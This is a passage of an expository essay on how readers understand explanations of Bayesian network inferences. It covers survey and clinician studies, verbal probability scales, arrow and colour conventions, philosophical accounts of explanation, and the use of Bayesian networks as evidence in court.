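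Butz's thesis includes a fuller version of the survey, published as *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022). "XAI" stands for explainable artificial intelligence. The paper explains why the survey used a murder case. The researchers wanted to improve explanations for medicine, but medical professionals were hard to reach during the pandemic, and anyone can follow a murder case. They also expected people to abandon an online survey about a highly theoretical subject, so they turned it into a game.

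Each participant played the lead detective. The introduction gave the facts about Jane, Mark, the knife and the wounds. The detective's assistants then handed over note sheets that presented the same case in different formats. One sheet contained the plain network, which the researchers had disguised as another explanation method.

Participants explained in their own words how they interpreted each sheet and compared the formats at the end. Two people coded the answers independently and revised their categories three times. They recorded whether each participant reached a conclusion, whether the participant had doubts about it, and which features of a format the participant praised or complained about.

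The table below shows the main results, with a dash where the survey gives no figure. The survey gives no vote totals for Tree.

| Format | Easiest to understand | Most confusing | Most insight | Reaching a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 11 votes | – | 11 votes | About the same as Language |
| Scenario | 11 votes | – | 4 votes | 12 people had no doubts |
| Language | 4 votes | 8 votes | 3 votes | About the same as the plain network |
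| Table | – | 11 votes | – | 13 people reached none |

The plain network and Scenario apparently received 11 votes each as the easiest format, in which case some of the twenty participants must have voted for more than one.

In their comments, participants asked nine times for an explanation of the percentages, seven times what the arrows meant or how the drawings were produced, and six times what the colours stood for. They called Table confusing ten times. Five of these comments concerned the levels and four the "average scenario", which seems to be the survey's counterpart of the average trauma patient. Participants described the wording of Language as unnatural six times and the text as too long twice.

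### "Levels" and "infinite", explained and still confusing

The researchers had expected some of this trouble, so they had added reading keys (short statements of what the terms in an output mean) for the levels in Table and the label "infinite" in Tree. Participants still complained five times about each.

The complaints about "infinite" suggest one reason. Participants could not tell how it differed from "certain", which they also saw. Even with a key that defines "infinite" as the highest strength an argument can have, a reader may still wonder why the tree needs both words. The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, and a reader who has never heard of one is unlikely to guess that "infinite" refers to a division by zero.

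The levels pose a different problem. A reader can learn from a key that level 3 covers the effect of the findings on intermediate variables, but a detective wants to know whether Jane killed Mark. To answer that from the table, a reader has to know that level 1 contains most of what matters and the other two levels add detail. Someone who expects the levels to build up to a verdict will look for it at level 3 and not find it.

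The keys may still have helped. Every participant received them, so nobody knows how many would have failed to reach a conclusion from Table without them, and it might have been more than 13. The complaints do show that a definition next to a term was not enough for everyone. The requests about arrows, colours and percentages are easier to interpret, because in those requests participants said that an explanation was missing.

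### The good showing of the plain network

The plain network got the most votes for insight and tied for the most votes for ease. Only Scenario did comparably well. This is awkward for developers of explanation methods, which are meant to make a network easier to understand than it is by itself.

This particular network is probably part of the reason. Its nodes have labels such as "Jane and Mark had a fight" and "Jane stabbed Mark", and it is built so that the arrows between events follow time and cause. Someone who knows nothing about Bayesian networks can read the diagram as a sequence of events and get the story right. In a network learned from data, the arrows may not follow that order, and reading them the same way could produce a false story.

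The plain diagram also contains less that could confuse anyone. It has no levels, no strengths and no statements that one thing is "best explained by" another. A participant may find a sheet easy because it leaves out most of the reasoning. The coded answers suggest this, since the plain network got far more votes than Language for ease and insight but was hardly better at helping people reach a conclusion.

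People might have reached a conclusion without any of the sheets. The introduction already mentioned a knife, a body and stab wounds, and most detectives would suspect Jane from that alone. Each participant also saw the same case several times, so what they learned from one sheet could help with the next. A group that read only the introduction would have shown how much the sheets contributed. If most of that group suspected Jane, the result for Table would look worse, because its sheet would have made it harder for people to reach a conclusion they could have reached without it.

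### A small sample and a case made for one method

With only 20 participants, the figures are rough. Thirteen reached no conclusion from Table, but even if the 20 had been a random sample of the public, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The difference between 11 and 8 votes for the most confusing format could easily be chance. The survey also measured only perceived understanding, so the 12 people who had no doubts about Scenario could still have misunderstood parts of it.

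Butz and colleagues acknowledge that the case may have favoured Scenario, because Vlek and colleagues had designed the case for that method. It probably favoured the plain network for the same reason. It suited Table least, since Kyrimi and Marsh had designed Table for doctors comparing a patient with other patients. Butz and colleagues also created their own versions of all the formats for the survey, and they report that some were not straightforward to create. They found Table particularly difficult to evaluate because Kyrimi and Marsh's paper did not specify what a reader had to know. Some of the confusion may therefore come from how they adapted a medical table to a murder case.

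The formats also serve different purposes. Tree gives reasons for and against one conclusion, Scenario compares whole stories, and Language describes the most probable overall picture. A participant who wanted to know what happened to Mark would find the stories more satisfying than an account of how the findings affect intermediate variables. Language was the researchers' own method, but there is little sign that they favoured it, since it came second in the vote for the most confusing format.

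The most reliable result is the list of questions participants asked. If several of the 20 asked what an arrow or a colour means, the sheet did not make it clear to them, whether or not the sample is representative.

### Clinicians and the revised table

By the time of the survey, Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues had already revised the Table method. They described the new version in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (2020) and tried it on 16 clinicians, the readers it was meant for.

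One revision is invisible to the reader. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can require a division by zero, so they replaced it with the Hellinger distance:

$$D_H(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of the same value in the two distributions, for instance before and after the evidence. The distance is always between 0 and 1. It is about 0.89 for the stabbing story, whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.97, and about 0.05 for the accident, whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01.

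The revised text also omits the puzzling first line about insignificant change. The headings now give the direction of the effect, as in "Factors that support the INCREASED risk of COAGULOPATHY = YES", so a doctor no longer has to work out whether "support" refers to an increase or a decrease. Level 2 now shows how likely each intermediate variable is as well as how much it has changed. Some oddities remain, such as references to an increased "risk" of normal perfusion, which means that the patient's tissues are getting enough oxygen.

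In the test, the clinicians assessed ten real patients. For each one, they first judged the risk of coagulopathy, ranked the information by importance and said what they would do next. They then saw the network's prediction, with the explanation in half of the cases, and answered again.

The explanation did not make clinicians trust the prediction more (p = 0.82, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect). It also did not make the prediction more useful to them for confirming or revising their assessment, or change the actions they planned. Clinicians rated the risk higher with the explanation than with the prediction alone for patients who had coagulopathy (p = 0.048), but the explanation made no detectable difference for patients who did not (p = 0.98). With this many comparisons, one result just below the usual limit of 0.05 is weak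 evidence.

Kyrimi and colleagues also report that the explanation resembled the clinicians' reasoning. In 71% of the responses, it contained at least half of the factors that the clinician had named as important. But the program always lists at least half of the findings, and the comparison did not penalise it for listing extra ones. A program that picked half of the findings at random would also, on average, include half of what a clinician named, so the 71% is weaker evidence of this resemblance than it seems.

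A group of clinicians chose the patients for the study and included only cases that the network predicted correctly. The predictions also mostly matched what the participants expected. Kyrimi and colleagues suggest that this, along with the participants' long experience, is a reason the explanations did not affect trust or decisions. Because the network was right in every case, the study could not test whether an explanation helps a doctor notice a wrong prediction, which would be one of the best reasons for having one.

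The clinicians rated 65.2% of the explanations 5, 6 or 7 for clarity on a seven-point scale. (65.2% of 80 is not a whole number, so a few answers were probably missing.) The result looks much better than the survey's, but the two studies used different cases, versions and questions. The clinicians also reported only how clear the explanations seemed to them, and nobody checked whether they had read them correctly.

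Their comments resemble those of the detectives. They liked level 1 and found level 3 too wordy and complicated. One asked for colour coding, which might help in an emergency but would also need explaining, as the survey's six questions about colours suggest. Another asked whether a lactate value of 4.5, which counted against the prediction, would have counted for it at 4.6. They also had trouble with several terms, especially "partially support" and "partially do not support".

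One clinician asked why haemothorax (blood in the chest) was "very important" at the beginning and only "partially supporting" at level 3. The labels measure different things. A finding is "very important" if removing it would move the target further than removing all the findings together, which can happen when other findings move the target in the opposite direction. For example, if a patient's risk is 11%, the average is 10%, and the risk without the haemothorax is 6%, then removing the haemothorax changes the risk by 5 percentage points, while removing all the findings changes it by only 1.

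"Partially support" applies to variables with more than two values, such as an injury that can be mild, moderate or severe. A finding might raise the probability of a severe injury, as the rest of the evidence does, but move the probability of a moderate one in the opposite direction from the rest. The clinician certainly knew what a haemothorax was, but reconciling the two labels also required knowing the program's definitions of them, which the output did not include.

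## Terms, levels, probability words, arrows and colours that readers must know

Explanation outputs depend on numbered levels, probability words, arrows and colours, as well as labels such as "very important" and "partially supporting". These conventions have an exact meaning for the developer but often a different one for a reader who has had no introduction to them. Surveys and experiments have documented some of the resulting misreadings. For others, the only evidence is the definitions themselves, so the number of readers misled is a guess.

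### Borrowed terms and invented terms

"Prior", "posterior", "odds" and "likelihood ratio" are statistical terms. They mean the same in every program and anyone can look them up, but readers can still misunderstand them. In everyday English, "likelihood" means probability, and Kyrimi and Marsh use it that way in their table. In "likelihood ratio", it means how probable a finding is if the patient has the disease.

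A reader who doesn't know this may take the X-ray's likelihood ratio of 4.5 to mean that cancer has become 4.5 times as probable. In the lung cancer network that is nearly right, because the probability rises by a factor of 4.3. But if the prior had been 50%, the same X-ray would have raised it to 82%, only 1.6 times the prior. The mistake therefore matters much more for common diseases than for rare ones.

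Other terms, such as "causal support", have a technical meaning only within one method. *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks* (Sember and Zukerman, 2013), which first appeared around 1990, distinguishes causal support, which a variable gets from its parents, from *evidential support*, which it gets from its children. The program multiplies the two for each hypothesis, then scales the results to add up to 1, which gives the probability of each hypothesis.

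Their example has three competing hypotheses. A new finding raises the causal support for the first from 0.30 to 0.33, yet its probability falls from 45% to 43%. This happens because the causal support for the second rises by more, from 0.38 to 0.46, and earlier evidence has almost ruled out the third. With only two serious candidates left, one can become more probable only if the other becomes less so. A reader who takes "the causal support has increased" to mean "this has become more probable" would get the direction of the change wrong.

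Sember and Zukerman expected this mistake. Their program gives a longer explanation when the result contradicts what a reader would predict from the causal support. The longer explanation uses the same two terms, though, so it helps only readers who already know them.

An invented term made of ordinary words may be worse than an obviously technical one, because readers are less likely to realise that they need to look it up. Few people would look up "partially support" or "average scenario" as they might "likelihood ratio", and a dictionary would not help them if they did. Butz and colleagues encountered this problem while preparing their survey, and remarked that some methods "generate another structure that is in need of explanation".

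### Three meanings of "level"

The word "level" confused participants in that survey even with a reading key. One reason may be that the word has three meanings in Kyrimi and Marsh's table. Every level is a stage of detail, but level 1 is also a selection by importance, and level 2 is also a position in the network, between the evidence and the target.

A reader who applies just one of these principles to the whole table will misread it. Someone who takes the levels as ranks of importance will expect level 3 to contain the least important findings, but it shows how the important findings affect the variables at level 2. Someone who takes the levels as positions may look for a third row of nodes in the diagram.

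Sember and Zukerman also distinguish levels of explanation. Their *macro* level follows the main lines of reasoning along a path or through the whole network, and their *micro* level describes in detail what happens at one node. For a smoker with a positive X-ray, a macro explanation would trace the route from each finding to cancer, while a micro explanation would show how the two findings combine at the cancer node. "Micro" does not mean minor here, because Sember and Zukerman intend this level for results that clash with intuition, which are the ones readers most need explained.

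Lacave and Díez separate this distinction from the *level of detail*, which some systems control with an importance threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the level of detail because less important items also appear. An office worker who knows that a "high-level summary" leaves out details would expect a higher level to mean less detail.

Another meaning of "level" can confuse doctors, because in medicine a level is usually a measured amount, such as a blood sugar level. Variables in a network often have similar names. The insurance network that Babakov and colleagues showed their participants has a variable called "Damage Level", and readers could easily mistake a numbered "level 2" next to it for a degree of damage.

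### Words for a probability

According to Lacave and Díez, experiments have shown that people understand probability words better than numbers. Several explanation methods therefore translate numbers into words, using a scale that the reader usually doesn't see.

Butz divides the range from 0 to 1 among nine phrases. Those at the upper end agree well with ordinary usage, but those at the lower end cover higher probabilities than people take them to mean. "Very likely" covers 81% to 90%, and people take it to mean 85% on average, according to earlier experiments compiled in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026). "Unlikely" covers 31% to 40%, but people put it at about 20%, and "very unlikely" covers 21% to 30%, but people put it at about 12%. These averages are rough because the compilation mixes studies of different kinds, but the gap is large. In one of Butz's examples, the program describes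 a patient's 27% chance of diabetes as "very unlikely". A typical reader would think the chance was less than half that.

Everything up to 20% is "highly unlikely" on this scale, including both 1.16% and 5.0%, so an explanation of the positive X-ray in these words would show no change. This has little effect on Butz's method in normal use, because it mostly describes probable steps and uses the lower phrases mainly when a user proposes an alternative.

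Elsaesser (2013) has the same problem as Butz. *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems*, first presented in 1987, proposes eleven terms, on the theory that people can distinguish about five on either side of an even chance. The lowest, "highly improbable", runs from 1% to 8%, so it also covers the probability of cancer both before and after the X-ray. Elsaesser notes that equally wide ranges suit probabilities spread over the whole scale, but that some other spacing seems necessary where they cluster at one end. The probabilities of serious diseases usually cluster at the low end.

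The middle of Butz's scale has a different fault: "possible" (61% to 70%) is stronger than "plausible" (51% to 60%). Most speakers would rank them the other way round, since many things are possible but not plausible. A physician who reads that a diagnosis is "not plausible" may well drop it, although the term covers 41% to 50%, which is close to even.

"Possible" is a risky choice for a range only ten points wide. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports a synthesis by Mosteller and Youtz of 20 studies and 52 expressions, which found broad agreement across populations on most of the words, with "possible" the notable exception. The paper also cites research that includes "possible" among five expressions consistent enough for clinical use, but even that research places it between "unlikely" and "likely". Nothing suggests that readers would place it above "plausible".

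Averages also hide how much individuals differ. In an experiment reported in *Words or Numbers?* (2025), some participants received probability phrases from the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, and others received numbers. Those who got phrases translated them into very different numbers. To compare the two formats fairly, the researchers had to concentrate on those whose reading matched the intended figure. The panel publishes a guideline for its phrases, but it is loose, and "unlikely" can mean anything from 0% to 33%.

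How people interpret a probability phrase also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones. When events were equally common, people also took it to mean a higher probability if the consequences were severe. Lung cancer is both rare and severe, so the two effects oppose each other, and it is hard to predict what probability a patient will take "unlikely" to mean. Nearly every phrase for the probability of a rare disease will also be negative, which adds to the uncertainty, since *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports that people translate negatively worded phrases into numbers less precisely.

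Translating an explanation into another language can shift its meaning further. In *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022), speakers of English, French, German, Mandarin and Arabic drew icon arrays, grids of small symbols with some marked to show a proportion. Speakers of the other four languages marked fewer symbols for their counterparts of "likely", "probable" and "probably" than English speakers did, in some cases fewer than half. Only five expressions, including "almost certain" and "plausible", showed no significant difference between any of the languages.

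Explanations in words can still help readers reach the right answer. Elsaesser gave seven well-known probability puzzles to two groups of about 50 technical staff at the research company MITRE. Most people in the group that saw only the puzzles ignored the prior probability, as people usually do with such puzzles. The other group also read an explanation in words, and its answers shifted noticeably towards the correct range out of five. However, Elsaesser's explanations end with a phrase for the result, such as "highly probable", so a reader could find the right range without following the reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that these readers could roughly translate such phrases into numbers, but weaker evidence that they understood why the result was correct.

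### Words for a change in probability

If the same phrase covers both the prior and the posterior, an explanation has to describe the change between them, and the developer has to decide how to measure that change.

One option is to divide the posterior by the prior, as in a later version of Elsaesser's method that Lacave and Díez describe. A ratio of 2.5 to 5 counts as "much more likely", and a higher ratio as "a great deal more likely". The X-ray multiplies the probability of cancer by 4.3, so cancer has become "much more likely".

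Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, use the change in the logarithm of the odds instead. With natural logarithms, the X-ray gives

$$\ln\frac{\text{posterior odds}}{\text{prior odds}}=\ln 4.5\approx 1.5$$

The scale uses "weakly" for changes between 0.1 and 0.5, "moderately" for those from 0.5 to 1, and "strongly" for those from 1 to 10, so cancer becomes "strongly more likely".

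*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) measures the change in probability by subtracting the prior from the posterior. In its examples, a drop of 4 percentage points is a "slight" reduction, a rise of 28 points is a "moderate" increase and a rise of 32 points is a "great" increase. The X-ray adds 3.9 points, so it should count as a slight increase.

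People seem to choose words for a change in probability based on the difference between the two values rather than their ratio. Elsaesser and Henrion (2013), in *How much more probable is "much more probable"?*, tested this with MITRE staff in the late 1980s. The 19 people who returned usable answers read that the probability of an abstract "Event A" had changed, for example from 5% to 1%, and picked the phrase that best described the change. This gave 747 pairs of probabilities, each with a phrase. Elsaesser and Henrion then looked for the lines that best separated one phrase from the next. These lines would fan out from zero if people went by ratios and run parallel if they went by differences. All but one were nearly parallel, and the lines matched 72% of the choices.

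By these thresholds, a rise from 1.16% counts as "a little more likely" until the posterior passes about 10.5%. A patient with both a positive X-ray and shortness of breath has a 10.3% probability of cancer, so cancer would be only "a little more likely" than before. On the ratio scale, it would be "a great deal more likely".

The table shows how the X-ray in the lung cancer network rates on each scale, both with the network's own prior and with a prior of 50%.

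| Scale | What it measures | From 1.16% to 5.0% | From 50% to 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsaesser, later version | Posterior divided by prior | Much more likely | A weaker phrase |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Change in log-odds | Strongly more likely | Strongly more likely |
| Nyberg and colleagues | Posterior minus prior | Slight increase | Great increase |
| Elsaesser and Henrion | Lines fitted to people's choices | A little more likely | Quite a bit more likely |
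| Butz | Each probability by itself | "Highly unlikely" both times | From "not plausible" to "very likely" |

The ratio and the difference rank the two cases in opposite order. The change in log-odds is the same for both, because it depends on how informative the X-ray is and not on the patient's starting probability. All of these are legitimate measures. A doctor who wants to know how good the test is needs the log-odds or the likelihood ratio, and a patient deciding whether to have a biopsy is probably better served by the difference. But "strongly" and "slight" can both describe the same X-ray of the same patient, depending on the measure, so readers need to know which measure the word refers to.

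Elsaesser and Henrion's result is a reason to prefer differences, but a weak one for rare diseases, because they drew their probabilities at random from 1% to 99%. Out of 747 pairs, one would expect only one or two to have both values at 5% or less, so the line that makes the X-ray's effect "a little" is based almost entirely on larger probabilities. By contrast, Elsaesser's own intuition in the 1987 paper was that a rise from 0.91 to 0.95 might be "slightly more likely", but one from 0.01 to 0.05 "a great deal more likely". Elsaesser and Henrion also doubt that further research would improve the match much, since people differ too much in how they use the phrases. They recommend that any real system be able to provide the numbers behind its words.

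Readers also need to know what a word like "weakly" applies to. Babakov and colleagues used Sevilla and colleagues' method to explain why a car had probably suffered severe damage. The evidence raised the probability of severe damage from 12.8% to 55.3%, but the text for one line of reasoning ended with the conclusion that it "weakly raises the likelihood" of such damage. Several participants complained that the words did not match the numbers. Both were correct, but "weakly" applied to one path through the network, while the numbers showed the effect of all the evidence together. On the log-odds scale, the word for the total change would have been "strongly".

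### What an arrow stands for

Lacave and Díez write that, mathematically, a link (an arrow between two variables) "considered by itself, has no meaning". The arrows and the missing arrows together represent which variables depend on which. An arrow is causal only if its first variable influences the second through some mechanism, and only the people who built the network can tell the reader whether they meant it to be causal.

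Most readers will assume that an arrow means causation, even when it doesn't. Lacave and Díez cite psychological research showing that people tend to interpret events in terms of cause and effect, and give this as a reason to build causal networks. The assumption is usually safe for a medical network built by hand, but it can produce false beliefs when the network is learned from data, and the program may encourage them. Sevilla and colleagues' text templates use "causes" for a step along an arrow and "is evidence that" for a step against it. This is a sensible way to spare readers the arrows, as long as the arrows are causal. For Pearl and Russell's network with an arrow from smoke to fire, the templates would produce a sentence about smoke causing fire.

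Explanation methods also draw their own arrows. Sevilla and colleagues draw them from the evidence to the target, much like those in Timmer and colleagues' support graph. For the lung cancer network, such a diagram would have an arrow from the X-ray to cancer, and a reader who took the arrow as causal would conclude that X-rays cause cancer.

Nyberg and colleagues keep the network's arrows and show the reasoning by highlighting them one after another. In their example, people can catch a made-up skin condition at a certain beach. Using sunscreen suggests that someone went to the beach, which raises the probability that they have the condition. The animation therefore follows the arrow from beach to sunscreen backwards, then the arrow from beach to condition forwards. This is correct, but a viewer who assumes that reasoning can only follow an arrow's direction will wonder how sunscreen use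 can be evidence of going to the beach.

There is some evidence that people do think of them in that way. The arrows prompted repeated questions in the survey by Butz and colleagues, and even after an introduction, some of Babakov and colleagues' participants reversed a causal arrow or thought that inference against the arrows was impossible. Nyberg and colleagues cite Rehder (2025) on the trouble people have working out which observations can affect which variables. They also cite Pilditch and colleagues (2025), who found that even experts cannot predict how evidence will spread along a long path, or which of several paths is stronger. Even a key that explained a single arrow perfectly would not remove this difficulty, which comes from combining many arrows.

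The thickness of an arrow is also a convention. In a diagram of their own results, Nyberg and colleagues use it to show how much confidence a learning program assigned to there being an arrow at all. Most people would take a thick arrow to mean a strong influence, but with enough data a program can assign high confidence to a weak influence.

### Colours for sign, change, contribution and topic

Colour has no standard meaning in Bayesian network diagrams. Elvira, a program that several Spanish universities developed for building and explaining networks, uses colour in two ways.

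According to Lacave and Díez, the colour of a link in Elvira shows the sign of an influence. For two variables with the values present and absent, the link from $A$ to $C$ is *positive* if

$$P(+c\mid +a,b)>P(+c\mid \neg a,b)\quad\text{for every } b$$

Here $+a$ and $+c$ mean that $A$ and $C$ are present, $\neg a$ means that $A$ is absent, and $b$ is any combination of values of $C$'s other parents. The link from smoking to cancer meets this condition because smoking raises the probability of cancer whether pollution is high or low.

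All four links in the lung cancer network are positive, as long as high pollution ranks above low pollution, so they would all have the same colour. The colour does not show that smoking matters far more when pollution is low. "Positive" also does not mean good, since a positive X-ray is bad news for the patient. Elvira also has links of *unknown* sign, which can include influences that are neither positive nor negative for everyone. For example, if a drug lowered the risk of a complication in young patients and raised it in old ones, its influence would count as "unknown" even if the network contained exact figures for both groups. A reader would naturally think, wrongly in this case, that nobody had the data.

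The colour of a node in Elvira shows whether its probability is higher or lower than in the case the user compares it with. If a patient has a positive X-ray but is not short of breath, the probability of cancer is about 2.6%, which is higher than the prior of 1.16% but lower than the 5.0% after the X-ray alone. The cancer node would therefore have one colour when compared with the case before any evidence and another when compared with the case with only the X-ray. A reader could not tell from a printout which comparison the colour showed.

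In Nyberg and colleagues' interface, colour shows the sign and size of a contribution, and a darker green means a larger increase. The same scale applies to the name of an observed value, a highlight on the target's probability bar and the arrows along a path. On the name, the colour shows what that finding adds given everything else known, while on the bar it shows the effect of all the findings together. The target is a skin disease, so green means that the patient is more likely to be ill, but people used to traffic lights might read it as good news. The experiment could not show how often readers without training would make that mistake, because participants first completed a tutorial on the explanations.

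Babakov and colleagues coloured the nodes in their insurance network by topic, so related factors had the same colour. A reader who had learned Elvira's node colours would misread a shared colour as meaning that all the factors in that group had risen or fallen together. Some participants found the colours helpful, but said the written explanation helped their understanding more.

Numbers and bars in a diagram can also mislead readers. After the confusion over "weakly" in the car example, some participants asked for a diagram that changed with each step of the text. Nyberg and colleagues mention a more elaborate display, tried by other researchers, in which thought bubbles helped people keep track of changing probabilities without covering the network, though users still had to work out the causes in their heads.

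### Conventions that seem natural

A developer might reply that much of this needs no key, because people know that a longer bar means more, that "very likely" is more than "likely" and that an arrow leads from one thing to the next before they ever see a Bayesian network. The plain network did well in the survey by Butz and colleagues, which fits this view. So does the research that Elsaesser and Henrion review, in which people ranked probability phrases quite consistently. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale that helps medical experts estimate the probabilities for a network, and participants in the preliminary studies also interpreted the verbal expressions as intended.

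Most of this evidence is about order, however. People who agree that "very unlikely" is less than "unlikely" may still attach quite different numbers to both, as Elsaesser and Henrion also report. Readers who only need to know whether the X-ray made cancer more or less likely can understand "more likely" without a key, but those who need to know how much more likely also need a number or a scale. The designers of the scale for medical experts printed both words and numbers, but put the words near the numbers rather than directly beside them, so that nobody would take one for an exact translation of the other.

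A natural convention also helps only if the method follows it. Readers will rank "plausible" above "possible" regardless of their order on Butz's scale, and they will read an arrow from the X-ray to cancer as a cause regardless of how arrows are defined in the support graph. Such misreadings are more harmful than an unfamiliar symbol, because readers who wrongly take an arrow for a cause, or green for good news, have no reason to ask what it means. By contrast, several participants who did not know what "infinite" meant said so.

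## The argument that an unstated requirement leaves an explanation incomplete

If readers don't notice that they have misread something, somebody else has to realise that they need a key. Butz and colleagues think this is a job for whoever develops the explanation method. In the conclusion of their survey, they call it "essential to state what prior knowledge is required to understand the explanation". They do not argue for this at length, but one can reconstruct an argument:

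1. The purpose of an explanation is to make someone understand something.
2. Whether it does so depends on what that person already knows.
3. Some of the necessary knowledge is nowhere in the output, and the author cannot presume that the intended readers have it.
4. The author of the method is in the best position to say what this knowledge is.

The conclusion is that an explanation is incomplete if it does not say what its readers need to know.

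Kyrimi and Marsh could have stated once, in their paper on the Table method, what a reader of its tables has to know, or the program could print that statement with every table. Butz and colleagues ask for it only in the paper, since their sentence is about developing a method and their complaint about Table was about the paper.

Requiring every printout to state the knowledge it assumes is a much heavier demand. An emergency doctor who reads several such tables per shift would soon stop looking at a paragraph about the meaning of "support". But the doctor may give a table to a patient who has never seen the paper. Because the argument is worded only in terms of "an explanation", it can seem to prove the heavier demand when it proves at most the lighter one.

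### An explanation that nobody reads

The philosopher Carl Hempel would have objected to the argument's starting point. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014) summarises the account he published with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, in which an explanation succeeds if the facts it cites are true and what is being explained follows logically from them.

The ten numbers in the lung cancer network, the positive X-ray and the rules of probability together entail that the probability of cancer is 5.0%. By Hempel's standard, they explain the figure completely, even if nobody reads them. Hempel compared explanations to mathematical proofs, which remain valid even if a pupil cannot follow them. He knew that people also speak of explaining something *to* somebody, but he thought a theory of science could leave that sense aside.

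The account also allows irrelevant facts into an explanation. A valid deduction stays valid when facts are added, so the explanation could include the patient's shoe size. As Yuan and colleagues describe, Wesley Salmon fixed this in 1970 by admitting only statistically relevant facts, but his version still leaves out the reader.

Bas van Fraassen's theory, from 1980, starts with the question that someone asks. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, present a later version by Giovanni Boniolo that includes the asker's knowledge in the definition. The question has the form "why $P$ rather than the other members of $X$?", where $X$ is a set of possibilities that includes $P$. The asker $s$ has background knowledge $K_s$, which is part of a larger body of knowledge $K$, and asks the question in a context $C_s$:

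$$C_s\subseteq K_s\subseteq K$$

The context determines what kind of reason is relevant, such as a cause or a justification. "Because $A$" is an answer if $A$ is a reason of that kind, $A$ is valid and plausible in the context, and $P$ is more valid and plausible than its rivals in $X$.

Suppose a patient asks why the probability of cancer is 5%. If the patient wants to know why it rose from 1.16% before the test, the answer is that the X-ray came back positive. If the patient has heard that the X-ray detects 90% of cancers and wants to know why the probability isn't 90%, the answer is that cancer is rare and false alarms are common. Both answers are true, but neither would help a patient who was asking the other question.

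John Worrall objected that scientific explanations do not work by contrast, and that contexts and relevance relations make the theory needlessly complex. Naik and Turán mention Peter Lipton's reply to the first objection. They grant that the theory is complex but leave open whether the complexity is needless.

Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) treats explaining as an act in which a speaker says something to make a matter understandable to an audience. Peter Gärdenfors measures an explanation by how much it reduces surprise at an observation, starting from what a person would have believed without that observation. For someone who knows nothing about the patient, a positive X-ray has a probability of 20.8%. Learning that the patient has cancer would raise this to 90%, so cancer explains the result well, whereas learning that the patient smokes would raise it only to 22.2%.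 A doctor who already knew about the cancer would learn nothing from being told about it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl (2005) similarly define causal explanation so that a fact someone already knows cannot be the explanation for that person.

These theories support the premise that an explanation's success depends on what its receiver knows. But Gärdenfors, Halpern and Pearl deal with beliefs about the world, such as whether the patient has cancer. None of their theories was designed for the different problem of a reader who doesn't know what a column heading means, so they give little direct support to a duty to publish a list of required knowledge.

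Hempel's account does not refute the argument, though, because the argument is about explanations made for users. Yuan and colleagues note that in a decision-support system, any presentation that helps a user understand the conclusions counts as an explanation. If it were enough for the 5% to follow logically from the facts, the network's tables would already be a perfect explanation, and nobody would need a separate method to explain them.

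### The network as a calculator

Readers may need much less knowledge than the argument assumes. In Queen Mary University of London's *The fallacy of reasoning about evidence in Court*, the computer scientist Norman Fenton imagines an expert witness being asked how they divided 38,659 by 27,104 to get 1.42632. The witness could say "with a calculator", but instead describes the binary operations in the calculator's circuits and confuses the jury. Fenton thinks experts made the same mistake when they explained Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to jurors from first principles. He thinks jurors should supply the inputs and let a program do the calculation.

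Fenton is right about the calculation. A doctor can use the 5% without knowing how the program passes probabilities between clusters of variables, and explanation methods don't need to list this as required knowledge. But calculator users still have to know that division is the right operation, which number to enter first and what the result measures.

The same is true of the jurors in Fenton's example. A juror thinks there is a 40% chance that the defendant is innocent. The defendant's blood type matches blood from the crime scene, and an expert says that one person in ten has that type. The program returns a 6.25% chance of innocence. To use this result, the juror has to know that the 40% must leave out the blood evidence, and that "one in ten" is the chance of a match if the defendant is innocent, not the chance of innocence given a match. Fenton warns that people confuse the two, a mistake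 lawyers call the *prosecutor's fallacy*.

Fenton and Neil (2000), in *The “Jury Observation Fallacy” and the use of Bayesian Networks*, applied the idea to a case where they think most people's intuition is wrong. A jury acquits someone of a serious crime, and the public then learns that the defendant has a previous conviction for a similar crime. Most people now have less confidence in the verdict. In Fenton and Neil's network, however, the probability of guilt is 7.4% after the acquittal and falls to 5.0% after the news of the earlier conviction. This is another case of explaining away. Police sometimes charge people largely because of their record, so the record explains why an innocent person was on trial.

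Fenton and Neil want to show jurors such results without the theory or the probability tables, just as a forensic scientist reports a DNA match without teaching genetics. But the results depend on the tables. Fenton and Neil assume that a guilty person is 1,000 times as likely as an innocent one to have a similar conviction. If the factor were 5,000, the news would *raise* the probability of guilt from about 8% to 20%. They argue that such a strong link is unrealistic, and they may be right. But a juror who saw only the results couldn't tell whether the network had corrected a fallacy or was just based on a different assumption about reoffending.

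Such a juror could not spot a mistake in the inputs either. In one table, Fenton and Neil assume that ten people in a population of 10,000 have a similar conviction, but another table implies that only about one does. Using ten in both tables and changing nothing else lowers the final figure from 5.0% to roughly 0.5%, which strengthens their conclusion.

Calculators also give everyone the same answer, whereas two people can build different Bayesian networks from the same case. Hampson and van Leeuwen, in *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*, each built a network from the same Dutch verdict on an armed robbery. One spent about three hours and finished with 24 variables, and the other spent nine and a half hours and finished with 52. They deliberately compare only the structure of the networks, so the two might still agree on the probability of guilt.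 But anyone who wanted to judge that probability would have to know about many choices that division doesn't involve.

### Courts that were offered the analysis

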